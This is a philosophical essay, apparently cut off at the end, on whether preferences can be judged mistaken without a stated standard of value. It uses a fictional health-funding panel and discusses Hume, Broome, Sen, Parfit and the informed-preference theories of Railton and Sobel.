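# Whether Preferences Can Be Called Mistaken Without a Stated Standard of Value, and What This Means for Aggregating Them

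## The claim and the terms it uses

A preference is an attitude by which a person ranks one option above another. People often call preferences mistaken, as when a patient prefers a treatment that won't help her, or a voter prefers a policy that will hurt the group he wants to help. Calling a preference mistaken implies that it fails to meet some standard. Philosophers and economists disagree about what that standard is, whether it can come from people's preferences themselves, and whether someone must state it before calling a preference mistaken. The disagreement also affects every procedure that combines many people's preferences into one decision, from a committee vote to the use of human ratings in training an AI model, because some of those preferences will rest on error.

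### A panel and an official

Suppose a regional health panel of twelve has money for one new programme. It must choose between cancer screening for healthy adults and a course of exercise and breathing therapy for people with chronic lung disease. The panel's analysts expect screening to prevent five deaths a year and to lead fifteen people into treatment for cancers that would never have troubled them. They expect the lung course to prevent no deaths and to make four hundred people noticeably less breathless. Seven members prefer screening and five prefer the lung course. Before the vote, an official says that four of the seven are mistaken and that the panel should disregard their rankings. If the panel agrees, the 7 to 5 majority for screening becomes a 5 to 3 majority for the lung course.

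The numbers are fictional, but real screening programmes involve the same trade-off. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* estimates that screening for cervical, breast and colorectal cancer prevents around 9,000 deaths a year in England. Screening also leads to false alarms and overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating a cancer that would never have harmed the patient.

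The official's complaint also has real parallels. *A community jury study exploring the public acceptability of using risk stratification* reports that jurors considering cancer screening appeared to base some decisions on misunderstandings, such as the idea that all genetic risk of cancer comes from a single powerful gene. *Involving a Citizens’ Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports that 71% of jurors thought the PSA blood test for prostate cancer was useful before they heard the evidence, and 31% thought so afterwards. The jury had only fifteen members, and a change of mind after a briefing does not by itself show which attitude was mistaken.

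Two of the four members illustrate what the official must already know. Ruth thinks that every cancer found early is a life saved. Owen accepts the analysts' figures but still ranks screening first, because he thinks people should be able to know what is happening in their own bodies.

To call Ruth's ranking mistaken, the official needs to know that early detection often changes nothing and sometimes does harm. She also needs to know that Ruth wants screening in order to save lives. If Ruth would rank screening first regardless of its effect on survival, correcting her belief would not change her ranking.

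Medical facts don't settle whether Owen is mistaken. To say he is, the official has to hold that knowing about one's body counts for less than he thinks, which is a claim about value. There is no one obvious source for such a claim. *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* lists four criteria for health funding that jurors in Edmonton rated and ranked when researchers asked them about paying for drugs for very rare diseases: the number of patients affected, their initial state of health, their prognosis without treatment and the health they stand to gain. For the fictional panel, the number of patients and their initial health favour the lung course, while prognosis and the gain per person treated or screened favour screening. Whether Owen is mistaken depends on which of these criteria the official uses, or on how she weighs them.

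### Preference, choice, judgment, welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is comparative because it ranks X against Y, whereas words like "good" evaluate one thing at a time. It is subjective because it belongs to someone. "Owen prefers screening" is a fact about Owen, unlike "Screening is the better programme". The official can complain only because one of these statements can be true when the other is false.

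The definition of preference is itself in dispute. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, identifies four main concepts of preference and observes that we ask about people's preferences by asking what they would choose, like better or think would be better. His own view, which he defends again in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), is that preferences in economics are rankings of alternatives, all things considered. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants. If Angner is right, people can work competently with a concept they have not defined, and the same may be true of standards of value.

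A *choice* is an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not gone that far. One of its examples shows the difficulty. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Someone who inferred her preferences from her choices alone would conclude that she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple, but that the preference reverses when an orange is available. Votes on the panel are also choices, and a member may vote for screening because the chair is watching.

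Here, a *judgment* is a belief that something is so, and it can be true or false. Ruth's view that early detection always saves lives is a judgment. Philosophers have long disputed whether preferences can be wrong in a similar way. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a person with a desire wants the world to fit the desire, so a mismatch with the world counts against only the belief. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume infer that a preference can be criticised only for inconsistency or for resting on a false belief. Others hold that some or all preferences are a kind of belief. On the Humean view, only one of Ruth's and Owen's preferences is open to criticism.

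The same two people illustrate the distinction between *instrumental* preferences, which are for something as a means, and *final* preferences, which are for something for its own sake. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may well drop the preference if she stops thinking so. It can be hard to tell which kind of preference someone has. In a British survey of 603 people, *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, 65% said they would want a test for a cancer about which nothing could be done. They cannot have wanted it for the sake of treatment, but perhaps, like Owen, they wanted to know for its own sake. A respondent might also want the news in order to settle her affairs. Her preference would then be instrumental, and open to correction if she is wrong about what the test could tell her.

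*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some identify it with material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, some with a state of mind such as happiness, and some with getting what one wants. On the last view, the standard for judging preferences itself consists of preferences, and defenders of this view usually filter or refine them before counting them. Welfare is only one possible *value standard*, this report's term for whatever would make a preference correct or mistaken. The panel members, for example, are ranking programmes for other people, and some may care about fairness to the sickest as well as the total good done.

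Last, an *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgments into one ranking, score or decision. The choice of rule can settle the outcome even when no preference is called mistaken. Suppose the seven who favour screening give it 6 points out of 10 and the lung course 5, while the other five give the lung course 9 and screening 2. Majority rule picks screening, but adding up the points picks the lung course, by 80 to 52. The official's proposal would remove some rankings before either rule is applied.

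### The argument

A critic on the panel might answer the official as follows.

1. A mistaken preference falls short of some standard.
2. The standard cannot be that same preference.
3. One must be able to state the standard before one can tell which preferences fall short of it.
4. So a method that corrects or discounts mistaken preferences needs a stated standard first. Without one, the method either treats every preference as correct or corrects them by a standard that nobody has disclosed.

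Premise 1 is close to a definition, and the disagreement is about what supplies the standard. The economist Tyler Cowen writes that what we want is not enough to define the good, and that we must often judge people's preferences by other values. Robin Hanson quotes him in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* to defend economists' usual focus on preferences.

Premise 2 allows Owen's other preferences to serve as the standard for judging his ranking. If the ranking were its own standard, it could never be mistaken. But it can conflict with his other preferences, as when an addict prefers not to prefer smoking. *Mammography screening* found a similar mismatch: after information and deliberation, 60% of participants made a recommendation out of line with their own stated preferences about deaths prevented and overdiagnosis. Finding this mismatch required no outside standard, but it doesn't show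 whether participants should revise the recommendation or the stated trade-off. There may not even be a mistake, since the paper also suggests that laypeople weigh things other than the balance of benefits and harms.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The closest claim in the literature is Hersch's, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, which criticizes a proposal by Hausman. Hausman thinks that policy-makers may take people's choices as evidence of what is good for them without settling what well-being is, provided that people have true beliefs about the available alternatives, judge competently what serves their well-being, and choose with their own well-being in view. (The panel already fails the last condition, because its members are choosing for others.) Hersch objects that a policy-maker who is agnostic about well-being lacks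 a standard for checking whether someone judges competently or aims at her own good.

Hausman grants part of this. He writes that an economist needs "some notion of what is good for people", but thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. Elsewhere, in *Preferences, Welfare, and Normative Economics* (2011), he remarks that it takes no philosophical skill to see that people often prefer what is bad for them. Hersch answers that platitudes cover the cases nobody argues about. That seems to describe the panel's trouble, since everyone there agrees that illness is bad, and this platitude supports both programmes. Still, Hausman and Hersch are disputing how much of a standard one needs to have in mind, while premise 3 requires more, namely a standard one can state.

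Economists have long come close to treating every preference as correct. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* reports that they standardly use preference satisfaction as their primary normative criterion. Behavioural economists have since undermined the assumption that people's preferences are stable across contexts. One response, which Hausman (2022) describes in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, is to separate a person's true preferences from the manifest ones and use the true ones to guide policy. The critic on the panel will want to know what standard separates the two.

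There may be a third option besides the two in the conclusion. The philosopher Lenman points out that someone can hold that policy should follow people's preferences because democratic principles require it, while denying that preferences determine what is valuable. A panel that reasoned this way would give Ruth's and Owen's preferences full weight without calling either of them correct. A panel could also count votes as fallible evidence about a question whose answer doesn't depend on the votes. The critic can reply that giving a preference full weight is treating it as correct for the purpose at hand. That saves the conclusion, but it changes "treats as correct" from a description of what the panel believes to a description of how it counts preferences.

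### Four readings of "must be specified"

People who accept the argument tend to summarize it by saying that the standard must be specified first. This can mean at least four things.

- A standard must exist. Something makes Owen's ranking fall short, whether or not anybody knows what it is.
- The judge must grasp it. The official can tell rankings that meet the standard from rankings that do not.
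- The judge must be able to put it in words.
- Someone must publish it, so that others can check the judge's verdicts.

A standard can exist that nobody is able to state. Suppose one of the two programmes would do more good for the region. The official spent twenty years on cancer and respiratory wards. When she reads two patients' histories, she can say which of them has it worse, and her answers stay the same from month to month and agree with what the patients later say. But she cannot say how many people relieved of breathlessness make up for one death prevented, and she takes back every figure she tries when she considers the next case. Here the existence reading is true and the reading about words is false. If her ward experience does track the good the programmes would do, the grasp reading is also true.

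A sceptic will question whether steady answers show a grasp of the standard. They may show only a habit, and it is hard to tell the two apart without a stated standard to compare the answers with. Premise 3 depends on whether people can know particular cases before they have the general account, which is itself disputed.

The official needs to understand the standard of value, because its existence alone doesn't let her tell whose preferences are mistaken. Suppose a colleague guesses which four members are mistaken and gives her their names. Even if the guess is right, she still cannot tell that they are mistaken.

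She might also have put her standard into words but not shared it. Suppose her formula counts one death prevented as equal to fifty people relieved of breathlessness, and subtracts two for each overdiagnosed patient. Screening then scores 5 × 50 − 15 × 2 = 220 and the lung course scores 400, so Owen's ranking is mistaken by her formula. If he could see the formula, he could work out that the two programmes tie when one death counts for eighty-six people relieved, and that his ranking is right above that figure. He could then dispute the fifty. Readers of real guidelines often can't do this, because the standard isn't stated. *Mammography screening* cites a systematic review of cancer screening guidelines that found none that defined how much benefit would justify a recommendation to screen, given the harms. The committees may have had a threshold in mind, or a feel for one, or neither.

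The numbered argument switches between these readings. Premise 1 requires only that a standard exist, while premise 3 concerns whether it can be stated. The final complaint, that nobody has disclosed the standard, concerns publication. It rests on a different kind of reason, which is that four people are about to lose their say and have some claim to know why. They would have that claim even if the official could judge well without being able to put the standard into words.

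If premise 3 holds only on the grasp reading, then so does the conclusion, and a method for discounting mistaken preferences needs a competent judge but no stated standard. The critic can reply that an aggregation rule is a procedure, and the clerk who carries it out has never worked on a ward, so somebody has to write down what the clerk should look for. The official can answer that the panel could make her judgment a step in the procedure. The clerk would bring her each ranking, and she would say whether it counts.

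## Ways a preference can be mistaken, and the standard each one needs

### False beliefs

Ruth wants screening because she believes that every cancer found early is a life saved. If that belief makes her preference mistaken, the mistake is of a kind that even David Hume, the best-known sceptic about criticising desires, would recognise. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume writes that a passion (his word covers desires and preferences) can be unreasonable in only two senses. Someone can hope for or fear a thing that does not exist, or can misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not achieve the end.

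Hume's reason is that beliefs can misrepresent the world, while passions don't represent anything. In this respect, being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. So he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. Even when a passion rests on a false belief, he thinks that, strictly speaking, only the belief is unreasonable. But the passion should end when the belief does. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent stops wanting it once he learns that it doesn't.

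Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives an everyday example. He brushes his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he believes this is good for them, but his dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers the worse way of brushing. We can conclude this from the facts about teeth and his own wish to keep his healthy, without a theory of the good life.

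However, a false belief doesn't make a preference mistaken if correcting it would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the fictional screening programme would find twenty cancers a year, the five that would have killed someone and the fifteen that would never have caused trouble. Ruth expects it to save twenty lives, but the true figure is five. If she counts one life saved as worth the relief of forty breathless people, she will value screening at 20 × 40 = 800, against 400 for the lung course. On the true figure, screening is worth only 5 × 40 = 200, even before she subtracts anything for the fifteen people treated unnecessarily, so her ranking reverses. But if she counts a life as worth the relief of a hundred people, screening still ranks higher on the true figure, by 500 to 400, leaving the fifteen aside, and her ranking stands despite her false belief. So the official has to know Ruth's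 exchange rate as well as the medical facts, but not whether the rate is right.

We could compare Ruth's preference with what she would prefer if she had all the facts, as full-information accounts of welfare do, or count only misunderstandings as mistakes, as the economist Douglas Bernheim does. Both approaches require someone to know the facts, and sometimes nobody does.

Broome imagines a valley where a river is about to flood one side or the other. Flood defences would leave every farmer modestly prosperous. Without them, half the farmers will be ruined and the other half will grow rich. Each farmer thinks the river will probably flood the other side, so they all prefer to have no defences. Broome stipulates that the defences are clearly better. He also assumes that no farmer is irrational or ill informed, since a one-off flood has no objectively correct probability. Everyone therefore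 prefers the worse option, though nobody holds a belief that an expert could correct. Someone who thinks that one-off events do have correct probabilities would say that at least half the farmers have theirs wrong. Broome is inclined to think that the government should not build the defences, because everyone opposes them. He regards this as a conclusion about democracy and still considers the defences the better option.

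### Preferences that do not fit together

A person's preferences can also conflict with each other. The usual requirement, *transitivity*, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If she prefers C to A instead, her preferences are *cyclic*.

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the *money pump*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays ten cents to swap it for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to swap B for A. She then has stamp A again and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

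A collector who sees this coming can make the first swap and refuse the second. She knows that if she takes B, she will then pay to get A back, and she prefers keeping C to ending up with A and less money.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this objection and describes a pump that works on people with foresight. Applied to the stamps, it starts with the dealer asking the collector for ten cents to leave her alone with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, free. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C, also free. The collector reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B, which she prefers. If she refuses to pay now, then, she will end up with B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of ten cents, so she pays, although she could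 have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Not everyone blames the cycle. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, suggests that the collector could judge a whole series of choices at once. She prefers ending up with A to ending up with A minus some money, which compares no better with B or C than A does. If she ruled out such outcomes, she could finish with A, B or C, but never with an A that she had paid for. In the original pump, she would have to refuse the last swap because of a stamp she gave up two swaps earlier, even though she prefers the dealer's offer to what she holds. Gustafsson holds that only the options a person can still reach should affect her choice. If he is wrong, someone can have cyclic preferences and keep her money.

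Even if he is right, the money pump argument relies only on the collector's own attitudes, chiefly that she would rather not lose money for nothing. If she enjoyed the swapping and thought thirty cents a good price for it, she would have no loss to complain of. The argument also doesn't show which of her three preferences is mistaken. She has to give up at least one, but dropping any of them would make the rest consistent.

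This looks like good news for anyone who hopes to find mistakes without a theory of value. Broome argues that the hope fails, using an example that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out in detail. Offered home or Rome, Maurice prefers to stay at home. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he prefers Rome. Offered mountaineering or home, he prefers mountaineering. That is a cycle. But Maurice has an explanation, which is that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So he is really ranking four outcomes, and he ranks them in this order:

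1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. going to Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down the mountains

Distinguishing the outcomes in this way removes the cycle, but the same method can remove any cycle. The stamp collector can say that a stamp she has bought back differs from one she never sold, or that a stamp acquired on an even-numbered swap differs from one acquired on an odd-numbered swap. If every difference may count, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences. Broome concludes that we need a rule for which differences may count, and he offers two. The first treats two outcomes as the same unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second treats them as distinct but requires people to be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way. Both rules assume that some preferences are irrational taken by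 themselves, which followers of Hume deny. Broome therefore thinks that a Humean must either allow every pattern of preferences or give up the Humean view.

Someone facing Gustafsson's money pump could make the same move. She could say that she prefers B to "A minus ten cents, when I could have kept A free", and so refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers with a principle that treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. So even his defence of money pumps relies on a requirement about what people may care about.

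In a well-known experiment that Mamou discusses, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the sure option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. The expected numbers of deaths and survivors were the same in both versions. Researchers usually call this pattern inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes people care only about how many live and die, and not also about the difference between saving someone and not letting someone die. The assumption is plausible, but the answers alone don't establish it.

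Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, similarly argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Erna, the dinner guest who left the last apple, looks inconsistent until you know about her manners. Mamou credits Sen with a case in which the choices form a full cycle. Your host offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Between the two apples, you take the small one so that your host gets the big one. In a later chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen answers yes.

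Sen's point also applies to groups. Kenneth Arrow proved, roughly, that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. His theorem requires the group's choices to be internally consistent, and Sen's 1993 paper extends it by dropping that requirement. If Sen is right, a panel whose choices seem to conflict from one meeting to the next may be following a norm that an observer has missed.

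Sen asks for something outside the choices, but it can be one of the guest's own values, which a Humean can supply. Broome, however, asks for a claim about which values it is rational to have.

James Dreier gives the most direct Humean reply to Broome in *Rational preference*, where he writes that Humeanism has "very strong attractions". He would ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home would mean turning down the mountains in particular. If Maurice does care, he will prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering, although nobody could ever offer him that choice, and his preferences are not irrational. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and doesn't care about the difference, his preferences are irrational. On this view, the differences that count are the ones Maurice cares about, and nobody has to say what he ought to care about.

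Mamou doubts that the test works. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves the city, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's, yet nothing suggests that she would rank staying at home above mountaineering in the imaginary comparison. Dreier could ask her about every such comparison, but that would be a lot to ask of someone choosing a holiday.

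Mamou's own defence of the Humean is that decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the person cares about. Given that description, transitivity rules out many combinations of preferences. Decision theory, and so the Humean's position, doesn't cover how to arrive at the description. This may rescue the Humean's theory, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a panel member's preferences are incoherent, since she has to choose a description first. Mamou acknowledges that his argument leaves Humeanism open to an objection about how the description is chosen.

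Dreier's question is more useful to the official because she can ask it. Suppose a member ranks screening above the lung course, the lung course above a vaccination drive, and the drive above screening. If she points this out and he says that he hadn't noticed and that nothing about the pairings matters to him, he has made a mistake by his own standards.

Thoma gives a reason to expect mistakes like this. People usually form a preference between two options by combining their attitudes to features of those options, such as less pain or more money, and they can combine them badly. If someone thinks losing ten cents is purely a loss but still prefers A minus ten cents to A, her preference misrepresents what she cares about. The standard is still inside the person, but it consists of the attitudes she started from.

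### Mistaken aims

None of this identifies a mistake in someone who sincerely cares about a difference that seems not to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about all parts of his future except Tuesdays. He is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, though on Tuesdays themselves he minds pain as much as anyone does. So he would rather have agony next Tuesday than slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows how the agony will feel and that he will hate it. He has made no factual error, and his rankings need not contain a cycle, since he always prefers pain on a future Tuesday to pain on any other day. Hume would not object to his attitude, but Parfit thought it plainly irrational.

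Sharon Street disagrees in her article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". According to Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she argues that the story has two readings. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so his earlier self schedules agony for Tuesday and his Tuesday self tries to cancel it, as if a new person took over his body once a week. The two sets of preferences conflict, and it is hard to say which are mistaken. In the second, he stays indifferent throughout, Tuesdays included. Street asks her readers to picture this second man, whom she names Indy, in detail. His psychology changes in a weekly cycle, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, rather like a monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy is strange, but he no longer seems obviously irrational.

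Chappell replies that Indy is no longer an example of indifference to future Tuesdays. If he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, he has the ordinary preference for having his pains when they won't make him suffer. In a dungeon, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. Chappell instead imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day and who discounts pain because it falls on a Tuesday. The man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when he will be brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday so that the date gives him no relief. A man who is really indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. Indy no longer seems reasonable if he makes that choice, and if he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such.

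This shows that much of Indy's appeal came from his detachment. It is weaker evidence that the man who takes the intense suffering is mistaken. Chappell says the man seems irrational, but adds that this is an intuition. Someone who sides with Street can agree that the man is very odd and still deny that he is mistaken.

To call him mistaken, Parfit's side must assume that the date of a pain is no reason to care less about it, whatever the person himself cares about. This is a small claim about value, since it leaves open what a good life consists of and how pain compares with knowledge or friendship. Street's side must assume that a person's reasons come from his own attitudes, so his preference can't be mistaken if he has his facts right and his attitudes are coherent. It must then say the same of a man who knowingly chooses agony to avoid a slight pain the next day, even though he will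 hate every minute of the agony.

Someone who appeals to simplicity to avoid both assumptions still has to judge which differences matter. Scientists distrust a theory with an arbitrary exception in it, and perhaps people should distrust aims with arbitrary exceptions, but not every preference about timing looks arbitrary to the people who have it. In another of Parfit's cases, you wake in hospital unsure whether you had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would rather have had the four hours. They discount a larger pain because it is past, and few of them feel they have made an error. Anyone who allows a pain's being past to matter, but not its falling on a Tuesday, is already judging which differences matter. Broome asked for the same judgment about Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

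Owen's preference is harder to call mistaken than the Tuesday man's. He has the facts right, and his wish for people to be able to know what is happening in their own bodies isn't arbitrary. The official can't claim that such knowledge gives him no reason at all for his preference. To say that relief for four hundred people outweighs it, she needs some idea of how much each is worth.

Hume denies that it is contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good, but in saying so he allows that a person can prefer it. So the official could agree with Hume about reason, call Owen perfectly rational, and still say that he prefers the worse programme. She would then have to tell the panel what makes it worse, and she could not work that out from the coherence of Owen's preferences alone.

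### The first two premises

Nothing here contradicts the critic's first premise, that a mistaken preference falls short of some standard. But the premise helps him less than he might have hoped, because the standard need not be a standard of value. For Ruth, it consists of the facts about screening and her own trade-off between lives and breathlessness. If the official disregards Ruth's ranking because it falls short of that standard, the critic cannot say that the official has relied on an unstated theory of the good.

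The second premise, that the standard cannot be the very preference under judgment, also stands, and the critic can strengthen it if Broome is right. Owen's other preferences were supposed to be available as a standard for judging his ranking. Broome argues that even all of them together cannot show that Owen is incoherent until someone has said which differences between outcomes may matter. On Dreier's view they can, once Owen says which differences matter to him. The panel can act on Dreier's view by asking its members which differences matter to them, though a member might sincerely answer that it matters whether something happens on a Tuesday.

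## Whether a person's better-informed preferences can serve as the standard

Dreier would ask Owen what matters to him now. Another approach is to ask what Owen would want if he knew more and thought more clearly. On this proposal, a preference is mistaken if, under ideal conditions, the person would not have it or would not want his actual self to have it. His *idealised preference* is what he would prefer under those conditions. The official could then correct Owen without a list of good things, because a better-informed Owen would supply the standard.

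In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives two examples of people whose present wants are a poor guide to their good. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone else would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Both would do better to follow the wants they would have if they knew more. Sobel defends *subjectivism* about welfare, the view that things are good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for them. For most subjectivists, the right sort is an informed desire. Such a desire makes the thing good for her, rather than just indicating that it is good, as a doctor's advice might.

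### Brandt's patient and Railton's traveller

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed to define "good" as "rational to desire". *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) describes his test for whether a desire is rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person draws on the accepted science of his day, other facts that public evidence supports, and logic, and repeatedly and vividly pictures every item that could affect his desires. Brandt called this "value-free reflection", and nobody tells the person what he ought to want. For example, the test counts a smoker's craving as irrational if it fades when he dwells on the facts about lung disease, but not if it survives the process.

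In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines an actual person, A, and a version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means. Railton asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because A+ may have different interests from A. For example, A+ has no use for more information, since he already has it all.

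Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this. He also knows how much Lonnie will dislike drinking clear fluids and how quickly they will help, so he would want Lonnie to want them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Railton explains the difference by saying that Tad's wants better reflected his interests.

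The two tests can give different results. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt's test requires only established facts, while Railton's requires full information. If scientists had not yet discovered that milk is bad for dehydrated people, Lonnie's craving for milk might pass Brandt's test but fail Railton's.

Lonnie's mistake, like Ruth's, is about means, and Hume could have explained it. The proposal matters more for Owen, who wants something for its own sake. Railton's definition covers such wants, and he puts no limit on what they may be for. He accepts that some people may need unappealing things to flourish because of how they are made. He would rather call a cruel desire morally bad than say that satisfying it could never be good for the person who has it.

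### Knowing what each life would be like

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare two drinks, but an adviser who ranks careers or marriages has to know what each would be like to live. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. On these accounts, as Rosati describes them, a version of us with full information about our possible lives would come to want us to pursue one of them, or any of several that tie for best.

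Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that using a person's better-informed preferences as the standard is unworkable. One of his examples is an adviser who has to know what each of your possible first kisses would be like. Once the adviser has experienced a few, he can no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody would. Wiping his memory after each kiss might solve that, but then he could not remember them all to compare them. The same problem arises wherever ignorance is part of what an experience is like. For example, an adviser who knows about every tumour a person will ever have is badly placed to know how it feels to live without that knowledge.

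Rosati also doubts that such an adviser would have any authority. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes her worry that a fully informed person may not be someone whose judgments the actual person "would recognize as authoritative". Someone who had learned every fact about every life open to Owen might be very unlike him.

Railton has a partial reply. We think we know how Lonnie's wants would change if he learned one fact about milk. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps we can get from Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus one small change at a time. Railton adds that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, and he calls that a big "if".

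Fumagalli distinguishes *ideal* preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from *informed* preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgment about the options she faces. He calls the theory based on ideal preferences untenable, but says the objections to it don't directly apply to the theory based on informed ones. This seems right about the first-kiss objection, since a person can have a well-informed preference between two restaurants without having experienced every possible kiss.

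However, if full information is not required, someone has to decide how much is enough for a preference to count as informed. Fumagalli says that this amount may vary with the person and the choice. A spoonful may be enough for choosing an ice cream. For deciding whether to have children, a description is probably not enough, and nobody can have the whole experience in advance, so the threshold has to fall somewhere between the two.

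### Vividness and order

Brandt's patient has to picture the facts repeatedly and vividly, but the same fact can be pictured more or less vividly. Suppose Ruth reads that screening will cause fifteen people a year to have unnecessary treatment. She might then watch a film of one of them recovering from an operation he didn't need, or a film about one of the five people whose lives screening saves. Both films are accurate. If the first turns her against screening and the second persuades her to favor it again, the outcome of the test depends on which film she watches last, or how often she watches each.

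*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a related worry, that deconditioning could extinguish desires whether or not anything is wrong with them. It quotes Brandt's reply that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". The book objects that "would" already goes beyond what actually happens, so Brandt has not separated the desires that would fade from those that conceivably could. This objection is a little quick, since a glass that would break if you dropped it differs from one that conceivably could. But whether a desire would fade depends on how many repetitions the patient must go through and what he must picture, so Brandt's reply helps only after someone has specified both.

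Railton sees a version of this problem. Giving someone the knowledge he needs to discover his interests may alter the psychology those interests depend on, much as asking people about their preferences can change what they say. Railton treats this as a measurement problem and calls for caution and a theory of how the procedure disturbs what it measures.

Sobel (in his later paper) describes a case in which people handle such disturbances well. To find out which ice cream a taster likes best, a careful tester has the taster clean her palate between flavours, keeps her equally hungry for each one and varies the order. Otherwise a trace of toothpaste might spoil whichever flavour came first. The tester needs no view about which flavour ought to win, since she chooses these rules to give the taster a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour would be like.

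This answers the worry about order when something like a clean palate is available. It is less clear what would serve as one for Ruth's two films. Alternating them would remove the advantage of coming last, but she would still see one patient harmed for each one saved, when the true figures are fifteen harmed and five saved. Showing them in that proportion would give the harmed patients three times as much of her attention, although one death may matter more than three unnecessary operations. The balance of the films might also change how much each outcome matters to her.

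### Enoch's dilemma

David Enoch's article "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges the whole approach of using better-informed preferences as the standard. Sobel's reply sets out Enoch's argument in detail, and we can state that argument in four premises.

1. Improving a procedure makes sense when the procedure tracks a fact that does not depend on it.
2. Subjectivists hold that a person's good does depend on her preferences.
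3. Subjectivists have no other good reason for idealising preferences.
4. Without a good reason for idealising them, subjectivists should go by actual preferences.

If the premises are true, subjectivists must either admit that idealised preferences track an independent good, and so stop being subjectivists, or keep idealising merely to avoid bad verdicts about people like Lonnie, which looks *ad hoc*.

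Enoch supports premise 1 with the example of a watch. It makes sense to check the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right and a fresh battery could not make it more accurate. The example is convincing, but it leaves open which independent fact a procedure must track.

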